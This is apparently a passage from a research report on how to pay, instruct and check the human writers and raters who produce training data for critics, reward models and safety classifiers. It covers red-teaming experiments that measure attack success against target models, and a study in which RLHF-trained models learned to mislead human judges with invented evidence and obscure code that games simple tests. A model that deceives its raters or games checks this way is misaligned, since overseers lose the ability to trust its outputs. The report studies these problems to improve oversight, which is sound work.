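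The team also wanted to stop workers from sharing methods, which would have made individuals look more capable than they were. A lone winner who helps one colleague succeed loses half the money. But two friends can still gain by sharing a method and pooling their winnings. If one outsider has also succeeded, a friend working alone receives $255, while two friends using the same method receive $340 between them.

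The bounty pays people for succeeding where others fail, whether or not their method is new. Someone who finds a second way to beat the same combination earns nothing more. This matters little when measuring how often people succeed, but a developer collecting training data would want to pay for the second method too.

### Prizes and leaderboards

A prize for the best entrant attracts people who think they can win, and the organiser knows the cost in advance. But the average entrant earns little. If 200 equally skilled people each spend ten hours competing for $10,000, each can expect to earn $50, or $5 an hour. Entrants who fall far behind have little reason to continue. If entrants are ranked by number of successes, the leaders have good reason to repeat an attack that works.

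A ranking can also be based on a score that rewards good judgment. In the debates at New York University, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

Every score is negative or zero, and higher is better. Suppose that after the first round a judge believes answer A has an 80% chance of being correct. The table shows what happens if the judge reports 80% or some other figure.

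| Reported probability of A | Score if A is correct | Score if A is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The honest report has the best expected score, because exaggeration gains little when the judge is right and costs a lot when the judge is wrong. In general, a judge who believes q and reports p loses, on average,

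q log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)),

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. A simpler score would not work. If judges earned just the probability they gave to the correct answer, this judge could expect 0.68 for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting 100%, so it would pay to claim certainty.

The penalty for extra rounds stops judges from continuing until they have seen most of the story. A judge who is 90% confident should ask for another round if it would probably raise their confidence to 92%, which is worth about 0.07, but not if it would raise it only to 91%, which is worth about 0.03. Judges often stopped too early, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came after a single round. The team suspects that judges also weighed the effort of another round.

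A judge who gives up at the start and reports 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three formats. In those three, they would have scored higher on average by reporting 50% at the start, even though they chose the right answer at least 74% of the time.

A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to their side, whether or not that side was correct. Raising that probability from 5% to 10% adds a full point, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.17. A debater who is losing badly therefore has good reason to keep arguing. Debaters lost no points for extra rounds, because a penalty might have led those who expected to lose to try to lose quickly.

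These scores didn't affect anyone's wages, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if they did. Judges earned an hourly rate, and the scores determined places on separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. A large prize for first place could also cause problems, because the mathematics works only if judges want the highest average score. A judge in tenth place with one debate left might report 99% in the hope of overtaking the others.

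### Paying for the effect on the model

Ideally, a developer would pay for how much each example improves the model. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, worked out how to do this for linear regression, a simple method of predicting one number from others. They define a data point's influence as

error on test data when the model trains without the point − error when it trains with it.

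If a model's error is 10.0% without someone's data and 9.8% with it, the data's influence is 0.2 percentage points. At $100 a point, the contributor earns $20. Data that make the model worse have a negative influence.

Richardson and colleagues proved that each contributor does best by reporting honestly if everyone else does and contributors believe their own observations are right on average. The developer needs independent test data, although the scheme can tolerate some careless contributors even if contributors supply the test data.

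Early contributors earn most. If the developer begins with Q artificial data points in place of real knowledge, the influence of the next real point after x others is approximately

2Q²r ÷ (Q + x)³,

where r measures how far the initial model is from the truth. With Q = 100, a point that arrives after 100 others is worth an eighth as much as the first, and one that arrives after 900 is worth a thousandth as much. This encourages people to contribute quickly, but it would make a poor offer to someone who needs a month to find a difficult attack.

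The method is hard to use for a critic or safety classifier. An exact calculation requires retraining the model once for each example, with that example left out. For CriticGPT's planted errors, that would have meant about 7,300 extra training runs. Richardson and colleagues approximate the result without retraining, but their proof covers linear regression and doesn't automatically apply to language models. Removing one example among thousands may also change the model's score by less than the score varies by chance between training runs.

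Adversarial examples raise further problems. If two people submit the same valuable attack, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both people could earn close to zero. Someone who submits a new kind of attack may also earn nothing if the test data contain no attacks like it. And anyone who learns what the test data contain can write examples to match. A developer might do better to measure each writer's whole batch. With 20 writers who each supply 500 examples, it could retrain the model 20 times, leaving out one writer's work each time, and use the results to decide whom to rehire.

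### When writers use chatbots

Any payment for finished text rewards people for letting a chatbot write it. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that data companies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for doing this. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and companies had caught "tons" of them among thousands of workers. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Some of these projects involve rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies, so the contractors' work resembles the training data for critic and reward models.

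An internal document told reviewers not to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Instead, reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They are not allowed to tell a suspected worker what gave them away, since that would help the worker hide it next time. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

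Researchers who hire crowdworkers also receive answers written by chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. These are shares of researchers, not of answers. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

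The usual precautions against chatbot use are weak. Researchers warn workers or disable copying and pasting, but a determined worker can retype the text. Of the 44 researchers who noticed chatbot answers, 25 excluded those answers and 13 took no action against the workers. Nine of the 155 people who answered the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

Screening writers doesn't solve the problem either, because the person who passed the interview may not be the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for platforms such as Outlier.

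Chatbot text can still be usable if it passes the same checks as human text. But the developer pays a person's wage for text it could have generated for a few cents, and probably gets less variety. Velutharambath and colleagues cite several studies in which help from a language model made different people's writing more alike. A developer could give current models the writers' instructions and compare the results with what the writers submit. If a writer's planted errors closely resemble the models', the developer has little reason to pay for them, even if the writer didn't use a chatbot.

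Workers who obey a ban on chatbots may still make little effort. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between models' answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices add noise to the data, and deliberately picking the worst answers trains a reward model to prefer them. Giving each worker some comparisons where the better answer is already known would reveal both problems.

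### What the instructions ask for

Some repetition that looks like laziness comes from the developer's instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traced biases in crowdworkers' writing for language-understanding tests to the instructions the workers had received. Other researchers have responded by giving workers as little guidance as possible, to avoid recurring patterns.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed the instructions for 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automation. Some instructions only asked for bad behaviour, while others defined each category of harm in detail. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

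The team then tested the effect of instructions in a simulation. They took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's and Gray Swan's, and had a model rewrite each set to target each of three areas of harm at each of three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the 20,812 valid results.

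| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without explicit definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Submissions in *Render Before Reading* cost $6.91 on average. At that price, raising the success rate from 14.4% to 21.7% would cut the cost of a success from $48 to $32. But the attackers in this study were models, and people may respond differently. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. A definition of harm in the instructions is unlikely to make a paid red-teamer refuse, and the red-teamer might find it useful.

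The evidence on examples and definitions is also weak for models. The team compared existing instructions that had them with ones that didn't, rather than adding or removing them experimentally. With only five original instructions, some other difference between them could explain the results. The team did vary the level of detail deliberately. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instruction named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when it named a narrower area, and 17.3% when it named one specific harm. The effect depended on the subject. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instruction but only 5.3% when the instruction named a specific harm, such as making ricin. The main patterns also appeared when the team used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

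A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better training data. If examples help because attackers copy them, the developer may get more successes but fewer kinds of attack. Definitions might have the opposite effect with human writers, who would submit fewer texts that don't count as harmful. A developer could test this by including examples in the instructions for a random half of its writers, then comparing the cost per confirmed success and the number of different methods in each group.

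## Does the writer's skill reach the trained model?

In an ideal test of whether the writers' skill matters, experts and crowdworkers would write from the same randomly assigned source material, with the same instructions and the same total budget. Researchers would train identical models on each group's examples, repeating the training several times because results vary by chance between runs. They would then test the models on natural errors and on new adversarial examples by people who wrote none of the training data. At $5 for a crowdworker's example and $50 for an expert's, $50,000 buys 10,000 crowdworker examples or 1,000 expert examples. Training another model on only 1,000 of the crowdworkers' examples would show how much of any difference comes from quantity.

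Nobody appears to have published this experiment for critics, judges or safety classifiers. The closest studies are mostly from 2021 and used small language models to answer questions about a passage or classify whether a statement followed from it. Current models start with far more knowledge, so the effects may differ in size.

### Trying to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, varied the writers' task rather than their skill. They randomly assigned workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either to write questions freely or to try to fool a model. Everyone worked from the same pool of opening passages from Wikipedia articles and earned 75 cents for five questions, or about $15 an hour. Workers trying to fool the model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay.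 The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions, at roughly 33 cents each.

The team made three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the part of the study in which people tried to fool a model called BERT. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions written to fool it, including those that failed. The third contained freely written questions about the same passages. The table shows how often another model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

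| Training questions | Average on 3 adversarial tests | Average on 12 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts to fool BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random selection of all attempts | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Freely written | 24.3% | 43.9% |

Training on attempts to fool BERT made RoBERTa much better on adversarial tests and slightly worse on the others. Keeping only the successful attempts brought no further gain on the adversarial tests and lowered its scores on the others by nearly 5 points. BERT itself scored about 10 points higher on the 12 other tests when trained on freely written questions than when trained on successful attempts.

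The writers' choices help explain this. BERT was good at questions about dates, so people trying to fool it avoided them. Kaushik and colleagues set aside 1,130 successful attempts for validation, and 50 of them began with "when". Among 1,130 freely written questions, 148 did. People trying to fool BERT also asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning. A set of successful attempts therefore covers one model's weaknesses in detail but leaves out much of what people ordinarily ask.

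Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set almost removed this drawback. RoBERTa then averaged 47.0% on the 12 other tests when trained with the random selection of attempts, and 47.7% when trained with freely written questions. The random selection still led by about 8 points on the adversarial tests. A developer that pays for every attempt but trains only on the successes may be discarding useful data.

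### Retraining the target after every round

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. One group wrote freely, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds.

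The final test contained almost 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any particular model. The model trained on the third group's statements got 84.4% right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on freely written statements, which implies that the latter got about 79% right. People averaged 93.2%.

The advantage took time to appear. Freely written statements produced the best model during the first four rounds, but its improvement soon levelled off. The people attacking the retrained model found it harder and harder to fool, and their statements became longer, more complex and more varied. Each of these statements cost about twice as much as a freely written one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value because buying more freely written statements had stopped helping much.

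This is compatible with what Kaushik and colleagues found. Their BERT never changed, so writers could keep earning bonuses with a trick that had worked once. Wallace and colleagues also had far more data on each text. They kept about 690 statements per paragraph from the third group, while Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had about three questions per passage. People writing freely are likely to repeat themselves over hundreds of statements on one paragraph, and having to beat an improving model pushes writers toward something new.

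The tests differed too. Wallace and colleagues found the benefit on new statements about familiar paragraphs, but the models from all three groups did about equally well on two tests with other material. Repeated rounds might therefore do more for a critic that will review one company's software than for one that has to review any kind of work.

The benefit was also about half as large when the researchers trained ALBERT, a newer and better model, on the finished statements. ALBERT scored 85.8% when trained on the third group's statements and 83.1% when trained on the freely written ones. It may have needed the hard examples less, or the writers may have fitted them too closely to the older model's weaknesses.

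### Help from linguists and software

Experts can guide crowdworkers instead of replacing them. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared three groups of crowdworkers, each of which wrote 17,500 examples over five weeks. The first group worked without guidance. For the second, linguists checked the data every week for shortcuts a model might learn. For example, if most false statements contained the word "never", a model could use that word to identify false statements without reading the passage. The linguists banned such words and paid workers 5 to 10 cents extra for meeting a challenge, such as writing a statement that shared no important words with the passage. The third group received the same guidance and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

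| Group | Cost per example, with linguists at $40 an hour | Accuracy of an existing model on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38 cents | 87% |
| Guidance | 50 cents | 82% |
| Guidance and chatroom | 60 cents | 84% |

The guided workers wrote harder examples with fewer of the shortcuts. Some models trained on these examples did better on a test of one targeted shortcut, assuming that a statement follows because it repeats the passage's words. But on two tests from other projects, the models did no better than those trained on unguided work. The chatroom had no measurable benefit. Guidance may help more than the experiment showed, because workers attempted the optional challenges in fewer than 30% of examples, and more than half of those surveyed said they would have done more for higher pay.

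Software can help crowdworkers too, but when Bartolo and colleagues tested writing assistants, a higher yield did not reliably mean a better trained model. The table shows four of their twenty arrangements, each with 2,000 training questions. The test scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

| How workers wrote the questions | Share that fooled the model | Hardest adversarial test | Tests from other sources |
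|---|---|---|---|
| Freely, without help | 0.63% | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Freely, with suggestions chosen because they fooled the model | 4.02% | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Trying to fool the model, without help | 1.86% | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Trying to fool the model, with suggested questions and answers | 9.46% | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The unaided workers who tried to fool the model fooled it less than half as often as those who wrote freely from suggestions, yet the unaided workers' questions trained a better model. Nearly all of those questions must have failed to fool the model. This agrees with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding.

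The results also disagree on whether questions written in an attempt to fool the model are better training data than freely written ones. On the tests from other sources, training on them raised scores by almost 7 points more, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found that it usually led to lower scores. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the benefit is greater with little training data, but this is hard to reconcile with Wallace and colleagues' early rounds. The studies also used different passages and target models, and no one has shown which difference matters.

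### Better labels from fewer people

More recent work has focused on the people who label examples rather than those who write them. Reward models depend on such labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested whether a few well-chosen human labels could replace a full set. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better reply in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices and then scores both replies in each pair. If it gives the reply that GPT-4o chose a low score relative to the rejected one, the label is doubtful.
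3. The software reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People label some of the other doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats.

The researchers compared this with using only GPT-4o's labels, adding the same number of human labels at random, and using only human labels. They trained a small model on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's replies to those of a version without this training.

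| Labels | Chatbot conversations | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues took their "human" labels from two existing collections rather than hiring anyone. They reversed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels because these conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels. Without those reversals, training on human labels gave 51.0% for conversations, only slightly better than training on GPT-4o's labels. The revised labels also served as the correct answers throughout the experiments. This probably made the task easier, because a reward model had helped determine the answers that later reward models had to predict.

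The study suggests a way to afford experts, though it doesn't compare them with crowdworkers. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers about 39 cents per comparison, and at that rate labelling all 161,000 conversation pairs would cost about $63,000. If only 6% of the pairs needed a human label, the same money would pay about $6.50 for each. Nobody has yet tested whether experts' labels on those pairs would produce a better reward model than crowdworkers' labels.

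A developer can also keep everyone's labels and give less weight to unreliable workers. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates each person's reliability during training, without any answer key. It treats the probability that person i chooses label y as

βᵢ × (model's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ) ÷ K,

where K is the number of possible labels. The reliability βᵢ is 1 for a perfect expert and 0 for someone who guesses. Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives a 10% probability to the one a worker chose. If the worker's reliability is 0.95, the formula predicts that choice only 12% of the time, so the disagreement is surprising and training moves the model toward the worker's answer. If the reliability is 0.2, the predicted figure is 42%, and the disagreement has much less effect.

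When each comment had one crowdworker's label, the method raised a small model's accuracy at identifying personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%. Training on the correct labels gave 96.3%. Ghiasvand and colleagues had deliberately combined the most and least accurate workers, so an ordinary group would probably show a smaller gain. The method made almost no difference when trained raters of similar quality had labelled the data.

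REALM could help a developer decide whose verdicts to trust when several people check adversarial examples. It can't assess the writing itself, because it needs a fixed list of labels. It might also fail when a misleading argument fools most of the checkers. In one simulation, two of three labellers gave the wrong answer 90% of the time on two-choice questions, and REALM still reached 76% accuracy, probably because the starting model already tended toward the right answers. If an argument also led the model to the wrong answer, REALM could rate the one expert who saw through it as unreliable.

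### When raters' weaknesses reach the model

Stronger evidence shows that a model can learn from people's weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judges' verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and the other on public votes on chatbots' replies. For the programs, a pilot study had shown that people usually checked code with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

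People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, which they could read, and ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in share of answers people accepted | People's error rate before | People's error rate after | Rise in share of wrong answers accepted |
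|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judges' verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Stories, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. They learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed people's tests but failed other tests. The judges whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, so giving raters more time may not solve the problem.

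Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill. A programmer who wrote harder tests would presumably have rejected some of the faulty programs, and training on those tests should have rewarded the trick less. But the experiment can't show how much a better rater would help, or whether the model would have found a subtler trick.

### Accuracy, difficulty, variety or a closer match

If experts' examples did produce a better oversight model, it might be because experts make fewer labelling mistakes, write harder examples, cover more kinds of fault, or write examples that more closely resemble the test.

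In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) tested some of these possibilities separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and measured the share of new problems it solved on its first attempt.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the tests instead of solutions to the same problems that failed | Up 3 points |
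| 40% hard and 20% easy problems instead of 20% hard and 40% easy | Up 6 points |
| Solutions by people instead of solutions by models to the same problems | At most 1 point |

The researchers could have made either change larger or smaller, so these figures don't prove that difficulty matters twice as much as accuracy. The automatic tests they used to measure correctness were also imperfect. Experts reviewed a sample of the tests and judged only about a fifth both correct and complete. About half of the solutions that had failed passed the reviewers' own tests. If the comparison in the table had similar mistakes, the true benefit of correct solutions may be more than 3 points.

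The case for accuracy is clearest, because the researchers kept the problems the same and changed only the solutions. REALM's results also support it, since its benefit disappeared when all the raters were reliable. A developer might therefore get part of an expert's advantage by having crowdworkers write examples and experts correct the labels.

The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Harder programming problems helped, but the linguists' harder examples did not improve results on other tests, and questions that fooled BERT were less useful than a random selection of attempts. An example can be hard because it requires a skill the model needs, or because it exploits a quirk that seldom matters elsewhere. Strict checking can also remove useful hard examples. Gureja and colleagues got better results by requiring solutions to pass two automatic tests instead of one, but requiring three or four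 made the results worse. The extra tests disproportionately removed solutions to hard problems.

Many of the earlier results can be explained by how closely the training examples matched the test. Training on attempts to fool one model helped mainly on other adversarial questions, training on repeated attacks helped on the same ten paragraphs, and the linguists' guidance helped with one of the shortcuts they had targeted. Bartolo and colleagues' most productive assistant had learned from questions in the same collection as the adversarial test. CriticGPT is a partial exception, since training on planted bugs also helped with natural ones.

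Variety remains the hardest explanation to assess. Wallace and colleagues' most useful statements were more varied than the others, but also more complex and harder for models. To isolate variety, a developer could take two sets of 1,000 planted errors from the same experts, matched for difficulty and accuracy. One set would have 20 examples of each of 50 kinds of error, and the other would have 200 examples of each of 5 kinds. If the critic trained on the more varied set found more natural errors, including kinds missing from both sets, variety would be worth paying for.
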